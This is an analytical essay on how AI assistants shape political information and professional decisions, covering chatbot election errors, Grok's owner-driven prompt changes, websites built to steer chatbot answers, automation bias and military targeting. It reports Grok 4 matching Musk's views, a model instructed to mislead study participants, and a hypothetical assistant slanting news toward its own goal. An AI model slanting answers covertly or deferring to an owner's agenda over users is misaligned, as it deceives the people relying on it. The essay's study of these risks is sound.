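Errors about how and when to vote have the most direct consequences. In the October test, 13.9% of answers to these questions were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on a third of the questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that the researchers had partly used a connection meant for software, where some of Claude's safeguards may not be active. The researchers said they had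 compared it with the ordinary website and found similar results. Wrong deadlines can keep people from voting without changing their opinions, much as Facebook's reminder could get people to vote. Random mistakes would favour a candidate only if one side's supporters asked chatbots more often or got worse answers.

Some of the apparent decline in chatbots' accuracy in 2025 came from their no longer refusing to answer questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asks chatbots about false claims in the news. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that the share of responses repeating such a claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Excluding refusals, the 2024 share was 26% (18 of every 69 answers). If the questions that chatbots used to refuse were no harder than the others, about half of the rise came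 from answering every question.

### Foreign propaganda

A chatbot's error rate matters less than how that rate compares with the error rates of the sources people would otherwise use. NPR and NewsGuard made that comparison in July 2026 by testing six chatbots and four search engines on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked each system two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

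In NPR's test, six chatbots corrected false stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the mistake. To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the story at all. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story. By that standard, chatbots did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above the search results did worse. Google's summaries corrected most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's did not.

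This is good evidence that a chatbot with web access can be a decent place to start. But it rests on 30 questions in English, and Google objected that few people ask questions like these. The stories also had published fact-checks that a model could find. Work by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, found that AI tools do worse where there are many doubtful sources and few reliable ones. That may be why similar systems had trouble with the false details that Suzgun and colleagues invented, since nobody had written a correction.

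A correct warning can come too late in an AI assistant's answer for some readers to see it. Meta AI repeated a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, and credited it to a magazine that had never published it. The warning that it could find no official confirmation appeared in the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped after two would have been misled.

Far more Americans read AI search summaries than use chatbots for news, so the summaries, which are the weaker product, also seem to have the larger audience. The Reuters Institute notes that Google withholds its summaries from many searches about breaking news, which limits the damage. A Munich court has nevertheless held Google liable for false statements in its summaries.

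### Owners: Grok and Grokipedia

Most of the faults so far were not deliberate. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes how AI companies have been drawn into partisan disputes. The clearest public record of an owner influencing a chatbot's answers concerns Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt, which included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, replied that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction affected which sources Grok chose, so a user would have seen an ordinary answer with ordinary links.

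On 14 May, Grok began replying to unrelated posts with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had promoted. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, and the company then began to publish its prompts. The prompt change was so clumsy that users noticed it within hours. The February line would have been much harder to spot from Grok's answers alone.

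In July 2025, after Musk complained that Grok repeated left-wing media, xAI officially changed Grok's published prompt. It instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a separate update, live for about 16 hours, that had made Grok echo the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones. The New York Times later asked successive versions of Grok a set of political questions and found that by 11 July xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left. An owner can evidently shift a model's politics with a few sentences of instructions, but not very precisely.

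Grok 4, released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and searched for the company's or Musk's views to match them. If that is right, Musk's views reached users without any instruction from him.

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes and readers cannot edit directly. Musk said it would correct what he called propaganda in Wikipedia. It opened with about 885,000 articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia. By January 2026 The Guardian had found ChatGPT citing Grokipedia on several subjects, including Iranian institutions. One owner's editorial choices can therefore appear in a rival company's answers, where readers have no reason to suspect them.

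The wording of the February and May instructions proves that somebody inside xAI wanted a slant, but not that the company's leaders did. Musk himself announced the direction in July and with Grokipedia. There are no measurements from these episodes of what readers believed afterwards. Accuracy tests would not have detected the episodes, since Grok 4 scored 95.0%, second among the six models that Suzgun and colleagues tested.

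### Governments: what Chinese models leave out

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that could undermine state power.

*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), written for NewsGuard, reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from refusals to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, rather than from false claims. These refusals are fairly easy to notice. A user who gets no answer about Tiananmen knows that something is missing and can ask elsewhere, so a refusal would do less harm than a fluent answer that omits the killings.

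Even when chatbots answer a question instead of refusing it, they can pass on a foreign state's claims. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site from a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly under the Chinese government's control. Although Copilot is a Western company's product, it gave the Chinese government's version because its search had found a page containing it.

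A country's censorship may also affect models built elsewhere. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The same happened with other countries where the media have little freedom. A model learns Chinese largely from text that Chinese censors have let through. This finding doesn't show that the censors meant to influence chatbots.

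### Outsiders: sites written for chatbots

Outsiders can't edit a model's system prompt, so they have to supply the pages it will find. The Moscow-based Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard concluded that the network was trying to influence chatbots' answers more than human readers. Lawfare adds that state propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, which makes them harder for a model to screen out. But publishing in volume doesn't seem to have given such outlets much extra reach through AI. In the July 2026 test, AI answers cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them. These sites did appear more often in answers where Claude failed to correct a false story than in those where it succeeded, which is one sign of harm.

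Planted pages did better in American local politics. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) examines 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight had found before the midterm elections. All 37 went up on 15 September, 36 of them within the same eight minutes. Ten posed as local newspapers. The Kalamazoo Beacon, for example, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in Michigan.

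The sites' design shows that they were built for AI chatbots. They explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, presented many articles in the question-and-answer format that chatbots tend to cite, and included a type of plain-text article list that few ordinary websites have. NPR could not find out who ran them. The Democrats' House campaign committee and one of the promoted candidates denied involvement.

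NPR then asked ChatGPT and Gemini 37 questions about the races. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, 17 of which cited one of the fake local papers. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT's answer began by crediting him with the most detailed published plan and linked to the Beacon. Gemini never cited the network, but it declined to answer seven questions. This difference suggests that a company can filter out such sites, though its chatbot may then answer fewer questions. NPR asked each question only once, so another attempt could have produced different results.

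Much of what these sites published may well be true, and the articles link to voting records and mainstream reports. The sites deceive by using a false identity and by choosing what to include, seldom mentioning rivals except with their weak points. This is paltering (misleading with true statements) aimed at AI systems.

Planted pages work best on topics with little other coverage, which researchers call data voids. If an assistant draws on five pages for each answer, it will rarely use a planted page about a Senate candidate who has hundreds of news reports, but it will almost certainly use one about a city council candidate who has only three other pages. When NPR asked ChatGPT about five council candidates in Michigan whom one of the sites had covered, ChatGPT cited that site all five times.

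Campaigns are openly doing something similar. NOTUS, a political news site, reports that two analysts from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign have built a tool that records what chatbots tell voters in each state and which sources they use. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised campaigns to repeat the same message across their websites, official records and press coverage, because models reproduce a consistent story more coherently. The practice isn't deceptive when a party does it under its own name, but it may give an advantage to the side that repeats itself most over the side with the better case.

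The 37 sites prove that someone intended to reach voters through chatbots and that ChatGPT passed the material on, but it is unknown whether any voter changed their mind as a result.

### No known case of an assistant with its own agenda

No documented case shows an assistant slanting news for a goal of its own. The closest case is Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk's posts, which nobody is known to have requested. But the model was deferring to its owner, and users could see its searches, which a system pursuing a private aim would have had reason to hide.

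The audits could easily have missed such a goal, because they compare answers with the facts and mostly ask each question once. To find one, researchers would have to change what the model stood to gain from a slant and see whether the slant changed with it. For instance, they could ask about laws that would restrict the model itself and about similar laws for another industry. They would also have to check that the slant persisted when the model had no sign of being tested. Until someone does this with news questions, the absence of cases is weak evidence that models have no such goal.

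## Professionals and officials who decide from machine-prepared information

A bad summary given to a police officer, doctor or minister can do more harm than a chatbot that misleads one voter, because their decisions bind other people. They have always relied on others to prepare their information. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, writing under a pen name for the CIA, describes intelligence work as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to a specialised service.

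AI is taking over part of that work. The CIA has produced its first intelligence report written without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Deputy director Michael Ellis expects all the agency's analytic platforms to include AI "co-workers" within two years. These tools will help to draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Ellis says humans will still make the important decisions. But if a machine has already chosen the cases, facts and options, the person who makes the final decision may have little control over it.

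### Twenty reports out of two thousand

Suppose an intelligence analyst has to judge whether a militia is about to attack a border town. Overnight, 2,000 reports arrive. Sixty suggest an attack, 140 suggest nothing unusual is happening (for example, that the fighters have gone home for the harvest or that the trucks are carrying cement), and 1,800 are irrelevant. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 67 hours, so software picks 20 for her to read.

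If the software drew the 20 from the relevant reports in proportion, six would suggest an attack and 14 would not. But its developers worried about missing an attack and trained it to put the most threatening reports first, so all 20 come from the 60 that suggest an attack. The analyst reads them carefully and rejects ten as hearsay. The remaining ten still all suggest an attack, because she never saw any of the reports that didn't.

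She sends a one-page assessment to a colonel, and a planning tool adds two options, an air strike tonight or one tomorrow. He can refuse both, but the page doesn't list the option of sending a drone to look at the trucks. If he signs, the file will show that two people approved the strike, although the ranking rule did more than either of them to cause it.

The analyst could test the software by reading a random sample of the 1,980 reports it left out. In a sample of 100, about seven would point away from an attack and two towards it, which would reveal the slant. Reading that many would take more than three hours. A sample of 20 would take 40 minutes and have a 77% chance of including at least one report that points away. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that AI shapes attention before conscious deliberation starts, at a level that conventional oversight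 cannot reach. Random sampling can detect slant at that level, but someone has to pay for the analyst's time.

Something similar happened in Detroit, where police ran a blurred image of a shoplifter through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. They put his picture in a line-up of six, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked him out. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours for a theft he had not committed. The contractor was free to choose anyone in the line-up, but Williams was in it only because the software had matched his photo to the image of the thief.

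### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

Even people who can see the contrary evidence often fail to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Psychologists first studied it mainly in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored accurate gauges in a simulated flight task, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it missed the event too about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

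Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, all the pilots who responded to a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead doctors too, even experienced ones. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of these suggested ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

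All these people had the evidence in front of them. The analyst with 20 reports is worse off, because nothing shows her what the software left out.

### Trust with and without feedback

Newer experiments test whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked psychology students 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against each student's own answer. Only some students were told the correct answer after each conversation.

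| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Persuaded by a model that had always been right | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had right and felt sure of | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had right and felt sure of | No | 38% | 48% |

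When students received no feedback, the model's accuracy made no significant difference. Students trusted the model from the start and lost that trust only when they saw it fail. Even students who noticed that a model was often wrong could not tell why. Those who had received feedback on an always-wrong model rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead students.

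A further experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed with them, an AI that had been right every time persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, so a good record helped the AI much more.

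This doesn't show that an officer would trust a machine over an experienced colleague. The human advisers were strangers who had just taken the same quiz, and they often had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as theirs. The students in the earlier experiments had no professional training, and nothing serious depended on their answers.

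The finding about feedback is still worrying for professionals, because many of them get feedback late or never. When software filters cases, they also tend to get feedback only on the cases it selects. If it selects 50 of 5,000 tax returns for audit, inspectors soon find out how many of those 50 taxpayers hid income, but they learn nothing about the other 4,950. The software could have a good record on the cases it selects and still miss most of the fraud.

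People may also give an AI authority without evidence that it deserves it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* reports four experiments with 1,305 people, including the repeated game with two boxes. In the basic version, one box held a guaranteed dollar. The other held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before the person chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only the second.

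In the second experiment, about 15% of people gave up the sure dollar when a random device had filled the box, compared with 42% to 45% when they believed an AI had made a prediction. No AI had predicted anything. Giving up the dollar can be reasonable for someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice and so expects to find $3, but these people knew nothing about the AI's accuracy and had no reason to think it could.

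Human experts had even more influence. In imagined situations such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice in 37% of cases when an expert had predicted their behaviour, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when nobody had. This doesn't conflict with the study by Jones and colleagues, which used untrained advisers. The influence may depend on whether people see the source as an expert. However, the predictions were about the participants' own choices, so a doctor reading a prediction about a patient may react differently.

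### How often people defer to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on whether it could distort the user's beliefs, whether the user handed over moral judgements, and whether the user handed over personal decisions. A user who wrote "I only trust your ethical guidance" would count as a severe case of handing over moral judgement.

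Each kind of severe case appeared in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. The most common was the potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076%. Moderate and severe cases together appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software. Signs that users had acted against their own values, by sending a message Claude wrote for them that they then regretted, appeared in 0.018% of conversations.

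The exact rates are uncertain because severe cases are so rare. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the highest figure. It could also have missed real cases.

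Sharma and colleagues point out that deference is not harmful in itself. Someone who follows a good doctor's advice is also deferring. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they usually could not see what the user did next or whether the advice was good. They also studied consumers rather than people at work. A commander who approves a machine's list without checking it would rarely tell the machine that it knows best, so this method would probably miss one of the most dangerous kinds of deference.

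### From phone records to target lists

Intelligence agencies were using machines to select suspects well before chatbots existed. The US National Security Agency's SKYNET programme searched phone records for travel and calling patterns like those of al-Qaeda couriers. Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work included interviewing militants, received one of the highest scores.

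One reported false alarm rate for SKYNET was 0.008%. If the program searched 50 million phones, 100 of which belonged to couriers, and found half of the couriers, it would flag those 50 along with about 4,000 innocent people. Only one in 81 of the people flagged would be a courier. An officer who knows only that the program picked these names out of 50 million could easily think each name was much more likely to be right. The public has never learned how analysts checked the names, or whether a score alone ever led to a strike.

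On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes the attack, based on interviews with officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon investigation.

The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Staff fed that database into Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 data sources, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

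Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People who think a machine has checked the data have less reason to check it themselves. This automation bias can let an old database error lead to a strike.

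Commanders can ask Maven for targets of a given type, such as radar stations, and have it rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Reports disagree about how much of this a language model does. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude, which runs inside Maven, as ranking targets and drafting legal justifications. Defense One (2026) reports that Claude does not directly recommend targets and works more like an interface to other software. The error at Minab was already in the database, so neither account would explain it.

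Human checks had weakened by then. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether anyone used an optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind a target, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In March, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans always make the final decision on whether to strike (Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*), but a human can make that decision without anyone having checked whether the target is still military.

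Speed makes such checks harder. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. It also reports the journalist Katrina Manson's view that the ability to cross-check is eroding. If 100 reviewers worked ten hours a day, they could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets but only 12 minutes on each of 5,000.

A targeting system also influences which question commanders ask. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that these systems mainly generate as many valuable targets as possible. They do not assess whether hitting more targets would win the war. A commander can review every target on the list without considering any option other than striking.

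There is no evidence that anyone used Maven to steer commanders towards the school, the way Samaritan steers officials in *Person of Interest*. Old data, haste and misplaced trust are enough to explain what happened at Minab.

### When a filter improves on unaided judgement

People also make bad selections without AI. Before the investigators' accounts became public, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that human analysts had missed both the changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information. That is plausible if the AI has access to the right sources, which Maven apparently did not. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence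 behind a target, and that it has already caught some anomalies.

Research on expert judgement supports Albergotti's broader point. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues compared expert judgement with statistical formulas across 136 studies in medicine and psychology. The experts were clearly better in only eight studies. In many of the others they did no better than the formula, and often they did worse.

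AI filtering can also help doctors. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, published in 2023, an AI marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. Radiologists using this method found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 when two radiologists read every scan without AI, and had 44% less reading to do.

Dratsch's radiologists did badly with wrong suggestions because the researchers had planted many of them. How much reliance costs depends on how often the machine is wrong. If p is the share of suggestions that are right, the least experienced radiologists in that study would be right on about

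0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

of scans. Suppose they would be right on 60% without help. The suggestions then improve their accuracy only if more than two-thirds of them are right. At 95% they would raise it to 77%, even though these radiologists would still accept most of the bad ones.

Relying on a system is therefore justified when someone has compared its results with what actually happened in similar cases and found that people do better with it than without it. For a filter, that comparison has to include a sample of what it left out. When one error can kill people, a good average is not enough, and a person should check the facts against a source outside the system before acting. At Minab, an internet search might have been enough, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

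## What is at risk for shared knowledge and democracy

A voter who doubts a chatbot can check its claims against another source, just as a commander can check Maven's target list. Democracy needs enough people to do this for someone to challenge a false belief before it decides an election or leads to a law. AI could weaken this protection across a whole society even if it changes each person's views only slightly.

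### Control over one's own beliefs

Epistemic agency is the control people have over how they form and revise their beliefs. Coeckelbergh (2025) argues in *AI and Epistemic Agency* that AI can reduce it without taking away anyone's freedom. His example is Claire, who grew up in a racist community and learned to believe that white people are superior. She later finds out that science doesn't support this and wants to stop believing it.

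AI could make it harder for Claire to give up her old belief. A political group could use it to target her with racist propaganda, or her feed could show her mostly people who share the belief. A system could also show her that skin colour and success are correlated in her country without explaining why, and she might take the correlation as proof. Coeckelbergh compares her situation to nudging, because she can still change her mind, but doing so takes a lot of effort and keeping the old belief takes none. He also sees a political problem, because some people and companies have far more power than others to shape what everyone accepts as true.

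Chatbots may also give people less practice at judging evidence. A search engine returns several documents and leaves the reader to compare them, while a chatbot merges them into one answer. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for the resulting feeling of knowing something without having judged it.

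Claire's story is a thought experiment, so it shows how AI could make beliefs harder to revise, not that it usually does. AI could also help her. She could ask an assistant what explains the correlation, and Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot can talk people out of false beliefs. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that assistants could protect people from deception, for instance by pointing out fallacies in a politician's speech or checking a financial adviser's recommendation for conflicts of interest. These researchers work at Google, which sells such assistants, but they also discuss the risks at length.

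This help depends on how someone else has set up the chatbot, which could also strengthen false beliefs. Marchal and colleagues also warn that people who let an assistant choose the questions as well as answer them may become less curious and worse at reasoning. There is little long-term evidence for this. In experiments described by Digital Watch, people who learned from chatbot summaries remembered fewer facts, but remembering less after one session does not show that they became less able to think.

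### Many people, one mistake

Homogenisation means that people's information and ways of thinking become more alike. Marchal and colleagues expect this to happen if most people rely on AI assistants that learned from overlapping data and have similar objectives.

Suppose 100,000 people in a town want to know whether the tap water is safe after a flood. If they use separate sources, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 people get the wrong answer and the other 90,000 can correct them. If they all ask one assistant that is wrong on 10% of questions, the average number of wrong answers over many questions is the same, but on one question in ten everyone gets the wrong answer and nobody has a reason to object.

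Comparing several assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. If five independent sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.9%

If all five rely on the same web page, the chance is still 10%. AI systems can also create this problem by repeating one another. In a scenario from Marchal and colleagues, an AI preparing a market report finds a fictional story about a company's collapse and reports it as news. Other systems repeat the report, and a reader who checks it finds several confirmations that all come from the same story.

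So far, the main assistants often behave differently. GPT-5.2 argued against conspiracy theories that three rival models promoted, and Gemini never cited the fake local newspapers that ChatGPT often cited. A user who compares assistants can therefore catch some errors. But few people have a reason to compare them on every question, and several models share some weaknesses, such as using English sources for news in Hindi.

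Variety is also hard to protect because each person may be better off without it. If one assistant is wrong only 5% of the time, each person in the town benefits by switching to it, but once everyone has switched, no neighbours are left who rely on something else and would notice its errors.

### How copying spreads a small push

People also learn by watching one another, so an intermediary that influences a few of them can indirectly influence many more. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a model in which customers decide, one after another, whether to try a new restaurant that is either good or bad. Each customer sees what earlier customers chose and gets a private recommendation, which is right with probability q. The company that runs the recommendation system cannot lie or hide results. It can only change q, and everyone knows the value it chooses.

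Let b be the shared belief that the restaurant is good, given everyone's choices so far. A customer follows the recommendation she receives if b lies between 1 − q and q. Outside that range, the evidence from earlier choices outweighs any recommendation, so she copies the crowd. The next customer then learns nothing new from her choice and copies the crowd too, as does everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade, or herding.

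Suppose b starts at 50% and q is 70%. The first customer gets a favourable recommendation and goes in, which raises b to 70%. The second customer still follows her own recommendation. If it is unfavourable, she stays away and b falls back to 50%. If it is favourable, she goes in, b rises to 84%, and everyone after her goes in too.

Suppose the restaurant pays the company to bring in customers. Once b reaches 70%, the company makes its recommendations slightly vaguer by keeping q at 69% instead of 70%. After an unfavourable recommendation, the next customer would still be 51% sure that the restaurant is good, so she goes in whichever recommendation she gets, and so does everyone after her. If the restaurant is bad, this change alone raises the chance that a herd forms in its favour from 0.09/0.58, or 16%, to 0.3/0.79, or 38%.

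Arghal and colleagues prove that a biased company's best strategy can include this kind of blurring. In their simulations, biased companies reduced customers' total welfare by 40% to 50% when the option they promoted was the wrong one. A company that wants customers to choose well can improve their choices, and never gains by blurring its recommendations. When a language model played the company's role, it chose levels of precision within 10% of the best ones for most values of b.

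The customers in these simulations were either perfect reasoners or language models, and real people may follow a crowd less readily. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of research on AI and elections, reports that people tend to give their own intuitions and experience more weight than what others tell them. Real customers also taste the food and tell their friends, while the simulated customers see only who went in. Experience corrects mistakes less well in politics, because a voter who copies the neighbours may never learn whether the other party would have governed better. The model could also understate the danger, since a real intermediary can hide results or change its system in secret.

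### When rulers can choose public opinion

A government's aims change with events, unlike those of the restaurant's owner, who always wants the same thing from customers. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what a ruling group would do if AI made it cheaper to change public opinion. The group needs a majority for whatever policy it currently wants. It can pay to shift opinion, but the cost rises faster than the number of people it persuades.

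Suppose a government wants to build a dam and 70% of the public agrees. There is an even chance that next year it will want to cancel the dam, and it would then have to bring support down to 50%. Let the cost of a shift be the square of the number of points, and suppose that getting its way is always worth the cost. If the government waits, it faces a 50% chance of paying 20² = 400, or 200 on average. If it first lowers support by x points this year, its expected cost is

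x² + ½ × (20 − x)²

The cost is lowest, at 133, when x is about 6.7. The government therefore gains by weakening support for a policy it currently wants, because shifting the majority either way costs less when the public is evenly divided. Kunievsky proves that a single ruling group never moves public opinion further from an even split.

The effect on public opinion is harder to predict when rival groups compete to shape it. The next government can easily sway a divided public, so each side has a reason to push opinion so far that the other cannot afford to reverse it. Cheaper persuasion can therefore leave the public either more divided or more united. Either way, competition need not return opinion to where citizens would have left it.

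The rulers in the model could be selfish, or they could be explaining a good policy to a doubtful public, but the model does assume that money reliably buys changes in opinion. A few companies already control the most popular assistants, and owners can shift an assistant's political answers, as xAI did with Grok. It is much less clear how far such control would change public opinion.

### Does mass persuasion work?

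Simon and Altay argue that people are much harder to persuade than these warnings imply. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, but the ads had minimal effect. Many people form party loyalties early in life. People are also fairly good at recognising false news, and more likely to doubt a true story than to believe a false one.

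Predictions about AI in the 2024 elections turned out to be exaggerated. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that six weeks before the US vote, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information. It says the alarm rested on very little evidence. Simon and Altay see the alarm as part of a cycle in which each new technology causes a panic. They consider politicians who lie, attacks on journalists and obstacles to voting more serious threats to democracy.

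A chatbot can only persuade the people it reaches. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with videos of people and real campaign ads in two experiments with 10,417 participants. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos and ads. In the first experiment, the chatbot and a video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

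The researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms to find people willing to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw an ad offering $1 for a conversation, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for ordinary video ads. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that video ads are only 1% as effective in real life as in their experiment, while chatbots keep their full effect. The median estimate for video ads among the experts they consulted was 14%. At that rate, the ads would cost about $7 per vote, far less than chatbots.

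These results are good evidence that a campaign cannot easily buy an election with ads or a chatbot, but weaker evidence about assistants people already use. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that millions of people now use chatbots to find or create election information. The models have also improved. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots only matched human persuaders, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now outperforms skilled persuaders in written conversation.

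Simon and Altay's explanation of when mass persuasion works is also a reason for concern. They point out that people quickly accepted that Queen Elizabeth II had died, and believe surprising facts about how continents form, because they trust the journalists and scientists who agree on these things. An AI assistant could earn similar trust. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, describes an assistant that is reliable on everyday matters its user can check, so the user also believes it on matters they can't check and lets it filter their news. We can learn little about such a relationship from studies of political ads, because few people trust an ad this way.

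### When one point decides an election

If one voter in every hundred switches from candidate B to candidate A, A gains a point and B loses one, so the margin changes by two points. That changes the winner if A would otherwise have lost by less than two points. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each. If 0.4% of voters in each state had switched to Hillary Clinton, he would have lost all three states and the presidency.

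A one-point change in people's ratings of the candidates usually has a smaller effect than a one-point change in vote share. Suppose voters rate their preference from 0 (certainly B) to 100 (certainly A) and vote for A if they are above 50. Raising every rating by one point changes the votes only of people who were between 49 and 50. If ratings were spread evenly along the scale, that would be 1% of voters. If 80% of voters had firm preferences and the other 20% were spread evenly between 25 and 75, it would be 0.4%.

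If two assistants favour different candidates, the net shift in votes is

reach₁ × shift₁ − reach₂ × shift₂

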